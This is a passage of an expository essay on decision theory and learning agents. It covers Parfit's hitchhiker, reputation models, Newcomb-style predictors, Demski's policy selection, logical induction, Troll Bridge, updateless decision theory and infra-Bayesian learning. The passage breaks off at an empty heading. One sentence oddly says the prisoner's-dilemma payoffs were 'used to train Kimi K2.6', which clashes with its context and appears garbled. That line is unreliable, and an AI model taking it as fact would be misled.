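Levine argues that with this order of moves the trap disappears if new drivers reason about the hitchhiker's incentives. A driver who sees a bad record can work out that the hitchhiker would now be eager to pay, since one payment would restore his reputation. The driver should therefore stop. Drivers who only count past payments will not stop for him, so his record stays as it was after his last ride.

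If drivers also stop at random on 1% of days, the man gets another chance to pay after about 100 days. Even if paying once then restores his reputation, he has lost about 10,000 points by refusing once to pay 1 point.

A driver who expects to meet the man again has a reason to take the risk himself. Suppose the payment is worth 1 to him, the detour costs 0.3, and he values each round at 0.9 times the one before. Suppose he also thinks the man either always pays or always refuses. If the man refuses after the first ride, the driver loses 0.3 and gives him no more rides. If the man pays, the driver gains 0.7 on that ride and on each later one, for a total discounted value of 7. He should therefore pick the man up if he thinks there is at least a 4.1% chance that the man pays, whereas a driver passing through once needs 30%.

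### When a good act looks bad

In the cases so far, wanting a good name either helps the man or makes no difference. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which that desire destroys the whole value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains the example and works out when the same thing happens elsewhere.

A motorist brings a car to a mechanic. The car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth *u* to the motorist and the wrong one is worth −*w*, where *w* is larger than *u*. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is bad and replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made but not whether the cars needed them.

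An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. If *u* is 1, *w* is 2 and the initial chance of a bad mechanic is 1%, motorists stop hiring the mechanic after eight replacements in a row. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and finds that the next car also needs one is therefore tempted to do a tune-up instead, which doesn't help the motorist but protects the mechanic's reputation. Motorists foresee this and stay away after seven replacements. The same temptation then arises after six, and the reasoning repeats for each earlier replacement. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the mechanic's best equilibrium payoff falls toward zero, which is what a mechanic without customers earns.

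In the hitchhiker's problem, as in this one, the other side can decline to take part, and then no one sees what the hitchhiker would have done. But Ely and colleagues prove that a game is never of this bad kind if participants see the lasting player's act perfectly, and drivers do see whether the man pays. If they suspect that he may always refuse, he can disprove it with a single payment, provided their suspicion is weak enough for one of them to stop.

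Suppose instead that one payment in a hundred gets lost on its way to the driver. If the driver never forgives a missed payment, an honest man would lose his rides as quickly as the man who experimented on 1% of his rides. He still wouldn't face the mechanic's temptation, because nothing he could do would look better to drivers while serving them worse.

In one variation by Ely and colleagues, the mechanic can also remedy the problem by giving customers money. If the gift is large enough to make a visit worthwhile whatever the repair, an honest mechanic can use it once to prove that he is not the bad type. The problem also disappears if motorists think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs. Ely and Välimäki find that the problem can be avoided when both the mechanic and the motorists have long-run interests.

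### One Newcomb problem or many

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) uses repetition to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. The argument starts from David Lewis's claim that Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. In game theory, defecting is rational in a single prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating can be rational when the game repeats indefinitely. Schmidt-Petri concludes that one should take both boxes if the problem occurs once and one box if it repeats without a known end. Nozick's description leaves unclear whether the problem repeats, so people who picture it differently can each think their own answer is right.

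On this view, the two players behave alike because their positions are symmetrical, so the predictor can match the agent's choice without special powers.

Woodward disputes this premise in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejecting Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. One difference is that a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting whatever the other player does, while Nozick's predictor need only want to be right.

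The conclusion about repetition is also too strong, because repetition gives the agent a reason to take one box only if the predictor responds to earlier choices. If the predictor reads the agent's probabilities and remembers nothing, two-boxing still earns more every time. Even if the predictor remembers, one-boxing is only one possible equilibrium under the folk theorem, and endless mutual defection is another. Schmidt-Petri's distinction is best understood as one between predictors that keep a record and those that do not.

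### A predictor slower than the agent

Kosoy and Demski discussed this distinction under Finnveden's post. Demski asked what Kosoy's learning agent would do if it met a predictor with much less computing power than its own. Kosoy replied that this depends on what the predictor bases its forecasts on. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it completely, so it discovers that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled and settles on one-boxing. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, the agent's choice in one round doesn't change the next forecast, so two-boxing keeps earning more and the agent settles on that.

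Kosoy doubted that an agent should have to do well against a weak predictor of the second kind. At the extreme, such a predictor could be a one-line program that always defects and, according to a comment in its code, does so because it knows the agent will defect. Demski agreed that an agent should not care about a predictor that weak.

They disagreed for longer about the predictor that learns. Demski supposed that so much time passes between meetings that the agent, because it discounts the future, prefers the immediate gain from two-boxing. With the Newcomb rewards used earlier, let the predictor fill the opaque box whenever the agent took one box last time. Taking one box then costs 5 now and brings 10 at the next meeting, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.4, the discounted totals depend on the first forecast:

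| Policy | First box full regardless | First box empty regardless | First forecast correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 16.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Always take both boxes | 18.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Kosoy's position fits the first two columns. The agent should take both boxes because it cares little about the future, so two-boxing gives it more of what it wants. If it could make a commitment that the predictor would see, it would take both boxes now and commit to taking one next time. With that commitment it would give up 2, at today's value, to gain 4, whereas by taking one box now it would give up 5 to gain the same 4.

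Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random, but was thinking of the predictor in the last column, which has time to study similar cases before the first meeting and so may get even the first forecast right. An agent that discounts heavily would then have been better off as a one-boxer from the start, so Demski did not think its preference for the present justified two-boxing. Demski compared the conflict to dynamic inconsistency, in which a person makes plans he will later want to break.

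Kosoy questioned whether the last column can describe a predictor that is much weaker than the agent, since the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to, and might instead decide early enough for the slow predictor to see its decision. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the first forecast is correct. If it had learned this by meeting many predictors in turn, it would already have learned to take one box.

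This last point is the strongest in Kosoy's favour, because it applies to any agent that starts without knowledge of the predictor. Kosoy adds that such an agent must care a good deal about the future, or it would have no time to learn, and Kosoy is mainly interested in what happens as γ approaches 1. In that limit, the record-learning predictor poses no difficulty. But Demski's case shows that a predictor's record and its forecast can differ. An agent that responds only to the effect of its choices on the record has no reason to satisfy a predictor that is already right about it.

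### Self-interest or precommitment

A man who pays to get tomorrow's ride acts from ordinary self-interest. Even Parfit's man, who never does what he believes will be worse for himself, would have no trouble paying a driver who kept a record. Levine describes reputation in the standard models as a "substitute for commitment" and notes that nobody needs a reputation when the other side can see the act before deciding.

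A man who pays to protect his reputation gets the same average of −1 as a man who has precommitted, as long as there are future rides to protect. He keeps his money when he knows the round is the last, when γ is below 0.01, or when no later driver will hear whether he paid. The precommitted man pays in all of these cases, so a driver who reads faces would carry him in the last round but leave the other man behind.

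What a learner does on the last day depends on whether it can tell that day from the others. Suppose it has met record-reading drivers for years, has one action value for paying in town and one for refusing, and has nothing in its state to mark the final round. It will pay on the last day because its estimates still favour paying, so a face-reading driver could safely carry it. If its state included the number of rounds left, it would learn over many such series to refuse in the last round.

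## Deciding early, and commitments that expire

A man with no later rides to protect will pay only if he has settled on paying before he reaches the cash machine. To learn whether settling early is worthwhile, he has to find out how drivers treat men who reliably pay and men who reliably refuse. Random experiments don't show him this because, as Demski points out in *Predictable Exploration* (2017), epsilon-greedy exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an act unpredictably, and taking the same act predictably can have very different results. For instance, the habitual one-boxer who took both boxes at random usually earned 15, but reliable two-boxing earned only 5.

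### Exploring predictably

The direct remedy is to choose experiments by a rule that the predictor can also work out. The man's calendar of marked days would be such a rule if a driver who reads his probabilities could also consult the calendar. The driver would then leave him behind on marked days, and if the man assigned values to plans, he would learn how much worse off he is when he reliably refuses to pay.

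Demski sees two difficulties with this. One is that the agent can predict its own experiments too. Suppose it estimates the value of an act by asking what would happen given that it took the act. If it is already certain it will do something else, the act has probability zero and the question has no sensible answer.

The other difficulty arises when the predictor has its own interests. In a prisoner's dilemma, if an agent cooperates on days its opponent can foresee, the opponent can defect on those days, so the agent learns to defect. Predictably exploring single acts also gives no information about mixtures. In Death in Damascus, an agent that predictably goes to either city always meets Death there. It would conclude that both cities are worth 0 and never discover that choosing between them with equal probability earns 5.

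Demski proposes exploring over policies to address this second difficulty. In a game where both players move at once, a policy can set the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than that estimate.

The payoffs used to train Kimi K2.6 show why this encourages cooperation. If the opponent cooperates with probability *x* and NicerBot with probability *y*, the opponent earns 2*y* − *x* on average. With *y* fixed, the opponent earns less the more it cooperates. But if NicerBot sets *y* to *x* + 0.05, the opponent earns *x* + 0.1, which rises with *x* until *x* reaches 0.95. An agent that sometimes tried NicerBot where opponents could see it could therefore learn that they respond well to it, and adopt it permanently.

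Demski admits that this story has gaps. Some of the agents Demski had been studying would defect against NicerBot anyway. Because an opponent's choices teach the agent which policies to use, a shrewder opponent might also defect on purpose until the agent adopts a policy that cooperates with much higher probability.

### A market in unproved statements

To solve the first difficulty, Demski separates what the agent knows when it picks a policy from what it knows when it acts. This uses a method of reasoning under limited computing time that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed in *Logical Induction* (2016). Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner may have a complete program and still not know what the program will return.

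Logical induction assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities as it computes for longer. It can be pictured as a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's current probability. Traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. Before anyone has calculated some remote digit of π, a share in "this digit is 7" should cost about 10 cents. If such shares regularly cost 30 cents, a simple trader could keep profiting by selling them. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can exploit them indefinitely. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar idea in which hypotheses bid for control of an agent.

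The statements can be about agents. For example, "The man's program returns 'pay' in round 500" is a claim about a computation, and the market can price it long before anyone runs the program that far. The market can also price claims about its own prices. A driver who ran such a market could therefore predict a man who thinks for much longer than the driver does, provided the man's conduct follows some pattern.

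*Logical Induction* also lists the method's drawbacks. The method wastes computing resources, doesn't decide what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the limit or after a very long time. Its inventors call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and the proposals that build on it share this limitation.

### Policy selection

Demski describes the resulting method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Suppose that in round *n* the agent has time to run its market for *n* steps. It also has a function *f*(*n*), which keeps growing but stays well below *n*. In each round the agent does the following:

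1. It runs the market for only *f*(*n*) steps.
2. It uses the resulting prices to estimate how well each of a limited set of policies would do, and chooses the best. A policy here is a program that takes the state of the market at a later time and returns an act.
3. It runs the market for the full *n* steps.
4. It gives the final prices to the chosen policy and performs whatever act the policy returns.

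The agent occasionally experiments with another policy at the second step. It picks these occasions by a rule that the short run cannot predict, so every policy keeps a probability above zero and the estimates remain meaningful. Anyone with enough computing time can predict the experiments, so a predictor that has run its own market for longer can foresee them and respond.

The set of policies must grow slowly, because an agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can identify the policies near the top and profit by betting that they will do worse than estimated, which lowers their prices.

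#### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. It can run the predictor's program to find out what is in the opaque box before choosing, and it then takes both boxes. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that agents of this kind take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent misses out on the money because of its extra computing power.

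For example, suppose an agent using policy selection thinks for an hour and the predictor thinks for a minute. The agent might choose its policy after ten seconds. It does not yet know what is in the box, and it can expect the predictor to work through the same ten seconds of reasoning and see the choice. It therefore chooses to take one box whatever it learns later. By the end of the hour it may have calculated that the box is full, but its policy is still to take one box.

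If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the agent does best by taking one box with a probability just above 95%. With the rewards used earlier, this earns almost 10.25 a round instead of 10.

Deciding early is harder for an agent that acts only on proofs. If it stopped thinking very soon, it could prove that one-boxing leads to the money. But to recognise when stopping is worthwhile, it would have to think long enough to see that the predictor's forecasts are reliable, and still stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do. Demski considers it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. A logical inductor can come to trust a stronger reasoner without a proof, so a suitable moment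 probably exists for it.

#### An agent built to plant flowers

Another of Demski's cases closely resembles the hitchhiker's problem. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it unrelated goals. The creator inspects the program and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting sets back the agent's goals, though less than never existing would. Once the agent is running, it gains nothing by planting, just as the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying once he is in town.

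Policy selection leads the agent to plant if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, because a policy of planting then raises the probability that the creator runs the program. But the agent may start with facts about itself, or with data from its senses, that reveal its existence almost at once. In that case it has this information before it chooses a policy, however short the first calculation is. The hitchhiker is in a better position because he can run the short calculation at the roadside, before he can know whether the driver will take him to town.

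### How early to decide

The method works only with a suitable *f*. If the agent chooses a policy too early, its estimates are nonsense. If it chooses too late, it already knows what is in the box, or that it has reached town. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" for this reason and offers no principled way to choose *f*.

A slower-growing *f* handles more problems but takes longer to produce sensible policies in any of them. In round 1,000,000, the short run has 1,000 steps if *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, and 20 if it is the logarithm to base 2. With the logarithm, the agent can decide before almost any predictor finishes, but it chooses its policy using a market that has run for only 20 steps.

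Adding stages would let a very short run decide how a somewhat longer run chooses the policy. A commenter on Demski's post replied that this protects the agent from learning too much but gives more power to the crudest stage. The commenter considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent could find the right moment to decide, after learning enough but before learning too much, only if it already knew which information to use.

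Another commenter suggested that the agent look for such problems at the very start and decide as soon as it recognises one. Demski answered that the market's first prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise anything. In the repeated problem, an agent can instead learn from earlier rounds how much thinking is safe. Kosoy outlined one version in the discussion with Demski. The agent can run programs on a computer, and the predictor can simulate the agent unless those programs need too much computation. When the simulation fails, the predictor assumes that the agent will defect. The agent can then learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. It needs no advance rule about how early to decide, because it treats thinking as an action with consequences.

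### The Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on some problems whatever *f* is. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski presents an argument mostly by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its side. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the agent then loses 10. Experimenting is a dumb reason, and so is a contradiction in the agent's own logic.

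An agent would be safe if it crossed because it expected to do well, but one that reasons about its own program can prove that it shouldn't cross. Let C be the claim "if I cross, I will lose 10".

- Suppose the agent can prove C. It can also prove that staying is worth 0, so it would not cross in the hope of a better result. If it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting or its logic must be contradictory. Either way the troll blows up the bridge, so C is true.
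- The agent has now proved that if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any sufficiently strong system that proves this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
- The agent therefore proves C and stays where it is.

The agent would give up a crossing worth 10 even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it regards the explosion as certain. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and still stop once it finds the proof. A slow-growing *f* delays this, but the short run keeps getting longer and eventually contains the proof.

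A simple reinforcement learner does no logical reasoning, so the proof doesn't affect its choice. If its starting value for crossing is high enough, it crosses, earns 10 and keeps crossing. If the value starts too low, it crosses only as an experiment, and each explosion keeps the value low. The starting estimates also determined the outcome for the hitchhiker who faced a perfect act-reading driver.

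One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sound, since an agent that proved its own logic consistent would thereby show it to be inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should work out where it leads, without assuming that only a mad player would make it and would play the rest of the game madly too. Otherwise the player could reject a good move merely because he never makes it.

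The version for policy selection is less secure, because Demski had not checked the proof sketch in detail and a commenter doubted the step that uses Löb's theorem. The commenter proposed testing it on a market in which one trader holds 90% of the money and strongly favors crossing. Demski expected this trader to lose everything once the market proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that the case needed more careful work.

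Removing the experiments would stop this troll from being a threat but bring back an older problem. An agent that can prove it will not perform an act can also prove any claim, however absurd, about what would happen if it did, and may reject the act on that basis. The danger is more remote for the hitchhiker, because the argument depends on someone who punishes the reason for an act, and his driver cares only whether he pays.

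### Learning from imagined rounds

Demski uses the informal term "logical time" for the order in which conclusions depend on one another. A chess player who considers moving a bishop may play out a game in his head, lose it, and decide against the move. The real move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time. An agent that predicts another's decision is trying to come later than that decision. But in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a player may do better by deciding first and letting the other find out.

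On this view, even a game played only once has a history. A player can work through similar games that are small enough, including the same game between players with less time to think, and respond to what happened in them. Two players who both do this can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, in which each does what the other did last time.

Demski applies the idea to a hitchhiker whose driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying facial expressions. Ekman has never met the hitchhiker, but he has seen many other people's faces and learned what those people went on to do. The hitchhiker decides in much the same way as they do, and the link between expression and behavior existed before either man reached the desert.

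In one participant's continuation of the story, Ekman has noticed that the man is lying, and the man wants a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, even if he now hides the lie better, because he was lying a moment ago and nothing has changed. He has to show that he has learned something since then. It is as if an earlier version of him had taken a ride and kept the money, an earlier Ekman had learned from this, and a later version of the man had died in the desert. The man must show that he has taken in all of this history and that he won't talk himself out of paying during the long drive. The participant added that this works only if both men imagine the same history, and they may have no reason to.

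Logical time partly answers the objection that a hitchhiker who is stranded only once would learn too late. Before the car arrives, he can imagine a thousand rounds in which the driver's response depends on the policy he is trying. He learns that paying is worth −1 and refusing −100, without suffering any real losses.

But the hitchhiker must base his imaginary driver on something. Kosoy made a similar objection about chess, asking how an agent could learn the rules without a sequence of real experiences. Demski agreed that it could not, and claimed only that an agent that knows the rules can improve by thinking instead of playing. Similarly, the hitchhiker can work out what would happen if he met a driver who reads faces, but he cannot learn from imagined rounds whether the next driver reads faces or is merely kind.

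Treating every game as repeated also raises the problem that the folk theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Demski notes that agents based on logical induction do not even take full advantage of the repetition. They learn from similar cases but consider only the reward of the present decision, which can leave them worse off in that same decision.

Demski suggests teaching an agent when to decide early by having it spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems drawn at random, trying to get the highest score in each. The agent could notice that in some of them it scores higher by deciding while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it notices this too late, its best option in the real problem is probably to take both boxes. Kosoy would rather study a population of learners that meet in pairs and see each other's source code, so that they learn from actual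 encounters how to reason about programs.

### Commitments that expire

A man still needs some way to hold himself to paying once he is in town, however many rounds he has imagined. A binding commitment would do this, but Kosoy's reason for wanting one has more to do with learning. Some predictors respond to what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent a reward, but only if the agent would have paid. An agent that sees only what actually happens has no clear way to discover such a rule. If it can bind itself in advance where the predictor can see, the commitment is an act, and the agent can observe how the predictor responds to it.

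At the roadside, the hitchhiker could commit to paying for each ride over the next 30 days, and later commit to refusing for 30 days. The driver gives him a ride every day in the first period and never in the second. He then knows what each commitment leads to, even though he has never refused to pay in town. He could also commit to paying with probability one half. If he then gets a ride on about half the days, he has evidence of how a driver who can read probabilities responds to them.

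Demski objected that an agent with this power might use it before it knows anything, making foolish commitments that ruin it forever. Kosoy replied that the commitments must expire. A hitchhiker who foolishly binds himself to refuse for 30 days loses only 30 × 99 = 2,970 points compared with paying, and can then use what he has learned. If he binds himself for life, he loses 99 points in every remaining round, whatever he learns. Expiry does not help if a single mistake does permanent damage, as with a driver who never forgives. Kosoy treats such traps as a separate problem that affects learners with or without commitments.

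The length of a commitment raises much the same question as the choice of *f*. A promise that runs out during the drive has no effect, because the man is free again by the time he reaches the cash machine. One that ends before the driver next reads the man's policy gives misleading results, as the 20-day trials did. Longer commitments avoid both problems but make each mistake worse. Demski disliked having to set an arbitrary limit, and Kosoy thought the agent might choose any finite limit as it went along.

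Demski listed some ways to do this. The agent could name a time limit at once, name a date on which it will name the limit, or count down through a sequence that must end eventually but whose length isn't fixed in advance. Demski would judge any such scheme by whether it helps an agent achieve low regret, but did not yet know which definition of low regret would be suitable.

Even when a commitment works, it may be unclear what the agent has decided. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, and grants for the sake of argument that they would use it before Newcomb's predictor moved. When the time came to choose, however, they would take one box without deciding to, carrying out a plan "blindly". This suggests that a learner should credit the reward to its earlier decision to bind itself, since the later payment involves no choice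 that it could evaluate.

Commitments also become more dangerous when several agents can make them. If the first to commit gets the better terms, each has a reason to hurry. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023) worry that this pressure could make early advanced AI systems commit much sooner than they otherwise would, before they are wise enough to do it well. Such a system might commit to a plan before thinking of possibilities that would have changed it. Macé, Clifton and SMK therefore look for ways to keep the benefits of planning in advance while allowing for possibilities the agent discovers later.

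### Updating the starting point

An updateless agent resembles one that has bound itself permanently at the start. In the wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited in May 2026), Demski writes that updateless decision theory works well in clearly defined problems to which the agent initially assigns high probability, but "in some senses, does not learn".

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the problem with an agent that initially thinks it is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards reward agents who, on Earth, would do whatever looks best given everything they have observed. For a hitchhiker in town, that means refusing to pay. If the lizards' reward is worth more than 99 points a round, refusing has the higher expected value under the agent's starting beliefs. An updateless agent therefore refuses, and it keeps refusing after years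 of evidence that it lives on Earth. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn, but broad beliefs are likely to include some worlds like Lizard World.

Demski suggests a remedy called Eventual Learning, which resembles policy selection applied to observations. On day *t*, the agent makes an updateless plan using the beliefs it held on an earlier day, *f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. On day 1,000, for instance, it might plan with what it knew on day 500.

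This delay suits the repeated hitchhiker well. On day 1,000 he plans using what he had learned by day 500, including how drivers behave and the evidence that there are no lizards. His plan doesn't use the fact that today's driver has already stopped, so he still pays. The delay works less well when one old fact stays relevant forever. If a predictor comes back every week with an offer that depends on the same coin toss, the agent eventually takes the result into account when planning, and stops paying. Demski uses Eventual Learning only to show that updateless choice and learning can conflict, not as a requirement of rationality.

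Several readers thought the essay exaggerated the problem. One said that an agent that updates normally can also have strange beliefs, such as that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that the updateless agent has this problem as well as the lizard problem. Another reader argued that lizards who reward an act may be balanced by other imaginary creatures who punish it. Demski conceded that the essay had overstated how often the lizards would win, but did not expect the rewards and punishments to cancel out completely.

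In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Martín Soto raised the more basic objection that an agent cannot tell in general which updates are safe. Another agent may be able to exploit the fact that it has learned something, but if it refuses to learn, it may stay wrong forever. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar offers could accept some and refuse others, and so get part of the benefit of each approach. Soto replied that the agent still faces the same dilemma in every single case. The two positions are compatible, but Demski's is more useful for repeated problems, since a learner can lose some rounds and still do well overall.

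Kosoy agreed that no agent can both learn and stay perfectly loyal to its starting beliefs. Kosoy thinks an agent should plan from its starting beliefs about the physical world but learn about logic from experience. Kosoy expects a suitable regret condition to imply something like Eventual Learning, but there is no proof yet.

Demski made a more concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its starting beliefs into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation over its policy. If they fail to agree, the agent does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. For example, given two equally likely hypotheses, one policy might gain 1,000 under the first and 1 under the second, while another gains 50 under each. The first policy has the higher expected value, but the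 products are 1,000 and 2,500, so the agent chooses the second. This makes it harder for a single hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as Lizard World, to determine everything the agent does.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noted that the method does poorly when the preferences under two hypotheses are nearly opposite, which leaves little to negotiate over. A milder form of this problem can arise in Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose one hypothesis is that the driver reads faces, and the other is that he is kind and carries everybody. An updating agent refuses to pay once in town, so the fallback is worth −100 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. Compared with this fallback, a policy of paying gains 99 under the first but loses 1 under the second. A bargain over this decision alone would therefore offer the kind-driver hypothesis only a loss. Demski had noticed the same obstacle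 in counterfactual mugging in 2024, and suggested that the losing side might accept such a bargain as part of a larger one covering many decisions.

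## Learners that plan for the worst case

However the hitchhiker binds himself, he needs a model of the driver to judge which commitments are worth making. A driver who simulates him is hard to model, because an accurate model of the driver would have to contain the hitchhiker, including the model he is trying to build. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a learner has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner and none can contain it. For the same reason, AIXI cannot represent a driver who predicts it perfectly.

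Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis does not have to describe the whole world.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. The hypothesis is an incomplete model that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The hitchhiker might consider the hypothesis "if I always pay, I get a ride on at least 90% of days". The set contains every distribution that fits this hypothesis, whatever the distribution implies about the weather, the driver's reasons or what happens to hitchhikers who refuse to pay. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, describes a similar use of incomplete models. An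 agent can group many detailed states into a few coarse ones, ignore how the details change, and still have a performance guarantee for the full problem.

The agent judges each policy by its lowest average payoff under any member of the set, and picks the policy for which this is highest. Under the hypothesis above, always paying earns at least 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9 on average. Always refusing could earn as little as −100, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens to a man who refuses, so the man pays.

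An agent with several hypotheses gives each a prior weight and chooses a policy that maximises the weighted average of their worst cases. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an early post on the theory, defines the agent's regret under a hypothesis as the best guarantee available under it minus what the agent's own policy guarantees. A family of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes this regret approach zero for every member as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The post proves that an agent maximising the weighted average learns any learnable family it has as its hypotheses. When γ is close to 1, the agent therefore earns at least about the best guarantee available under each true hypothesis in the family.

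Suppose the man also considers the hypothesis that the driver carries everybody, under which a man who refuses to pay is guaranteed a payoff of 0. If the driver does carry everybody, both hypotheses are true, and a man who paid forever would get 1 a day less than the second hypothesis guarantees. He therefore has to find out at some point whether the driver will carry a man who refuses.

### Counting what did not happen

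A plan with the best worst case in advance can look bad halfway through. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a pedlar spends the summer in the mountains or on the coast, and he has no idea whether the summer will be wet or dry. In the mountains he earns 1 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. On the coast he can sell tea, which earns 0.5 in any weather, or umbrellas, which earn 1 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one. Before the toss, his two plans have these average earnings:

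| | Tea, if sent to the coast | Umbrellas, if sent to the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry summer | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wet summer | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Umbrellas are the better plan because they protect him from the weather that would ruin his trade in the mountains. But if the coin sends him to the coast and he forgets about the mountains, tea guarantees him 0.5 and umbrellas guarantee nothing, so he abandons his plan.

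The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by carrying forward the value of the branch that the agent now knows it is not in. Aryal and colleagues write each member of a hypothesis as a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount of reward. Write μ(*f*) for the average reward under μ. The pair then gives a policy the value

λμ(*f*) + *b*,

and the value under the whole hypothesis is the lowest such figure in the set. In a simple case λ starts at 1 and *b* at 0. When the agent observes something, let *L* be 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for all others. The update is

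(λμ, *b*) → (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*f*)).

The first part keeps the outcomes that are still possible, at their old weights. The second part adds to *b* the average reward from the outcomes that are no longer possible.

For the pedlar, the coast keeps its weight of 0.5. The mountains contribute *b* = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one. Tea is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 in a dry summer and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.25 in a wet one. Umbrellas are worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in a dry summer and 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 in a wet one. These are the figures he started with, so he still sells umbrellas. The last step rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. Here it doubles the guarantee for tea to 0.5 and the guarantee for umbrellas to 1, which leaves their order unchanged.

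*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an agent which updates this way never disagrees with its earlier self about which continuation is better. So if paying was strictly the best policy at the roadside, reaching town gives the hitchhiker no new reason to drop it. The update requires the agent to know what it would have done in every situation it did not reach, which the post describes as a theoretical ideal that real agents do not meet.

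### Blackmail without a model of the blackmailer

Suppose that in XOR blackmail, the termite letter problem, termites come in 1% of rounds and cost the homeowner $1,000,000. A woman who always pays the $1,000 demanded gets a letter only when her house is sound, and loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 per round. If she always refuses, she gets a letter only when she has termites, and her average loss is $10,000 per round.

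A learner that values single acts learns to pay, because each time it pays after a letter it loses $1,000, and each time it refuses it turns out to have termites. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy explained how an incomplete model leads to refusal. An example is the hypothesis that termites come in 1% of rounds whatever the woman does, while letters may arrive by any rule. She can use this hypothesis without a model of the predictor. Under it, she loses no more than $10,000 a round on average if she refuses every demand. If the hypothesis belongs to a learnable prior, her average loss must therefore fall to $10,000 in the long run, and that happens only if she refuses in almost every round.

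Kosoy also considered a rival hypothesis, that termites never come in a round when the learner pays. The learner will never see a counterexample, because the predictor's rule makes the hypothesis true. But she can pay only if a letter arrives, and the hypothesis doesn't determine whether one will. In the worst case, no letter ever comes and she has termites every round, so the hypothesis guarantees only that she loses at most $1,000,000 a round, and it doesn't affect what she ends up doing.

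Causal decision theorists would reject the rival hypothesis because paying does not kill termites. Kosoy's agent can regard both hypotheses as true and act on the one that guarantees more, so it never has to decide whether to reject the rival.

A learner that compares whole policies would also learn to refuse, but slowly. Rare losses of $1,000,000 obscure the difference of $990 a round between the policies, so the learner would need about 55,000 rounds of each to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly.

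### Counterfactual mugging

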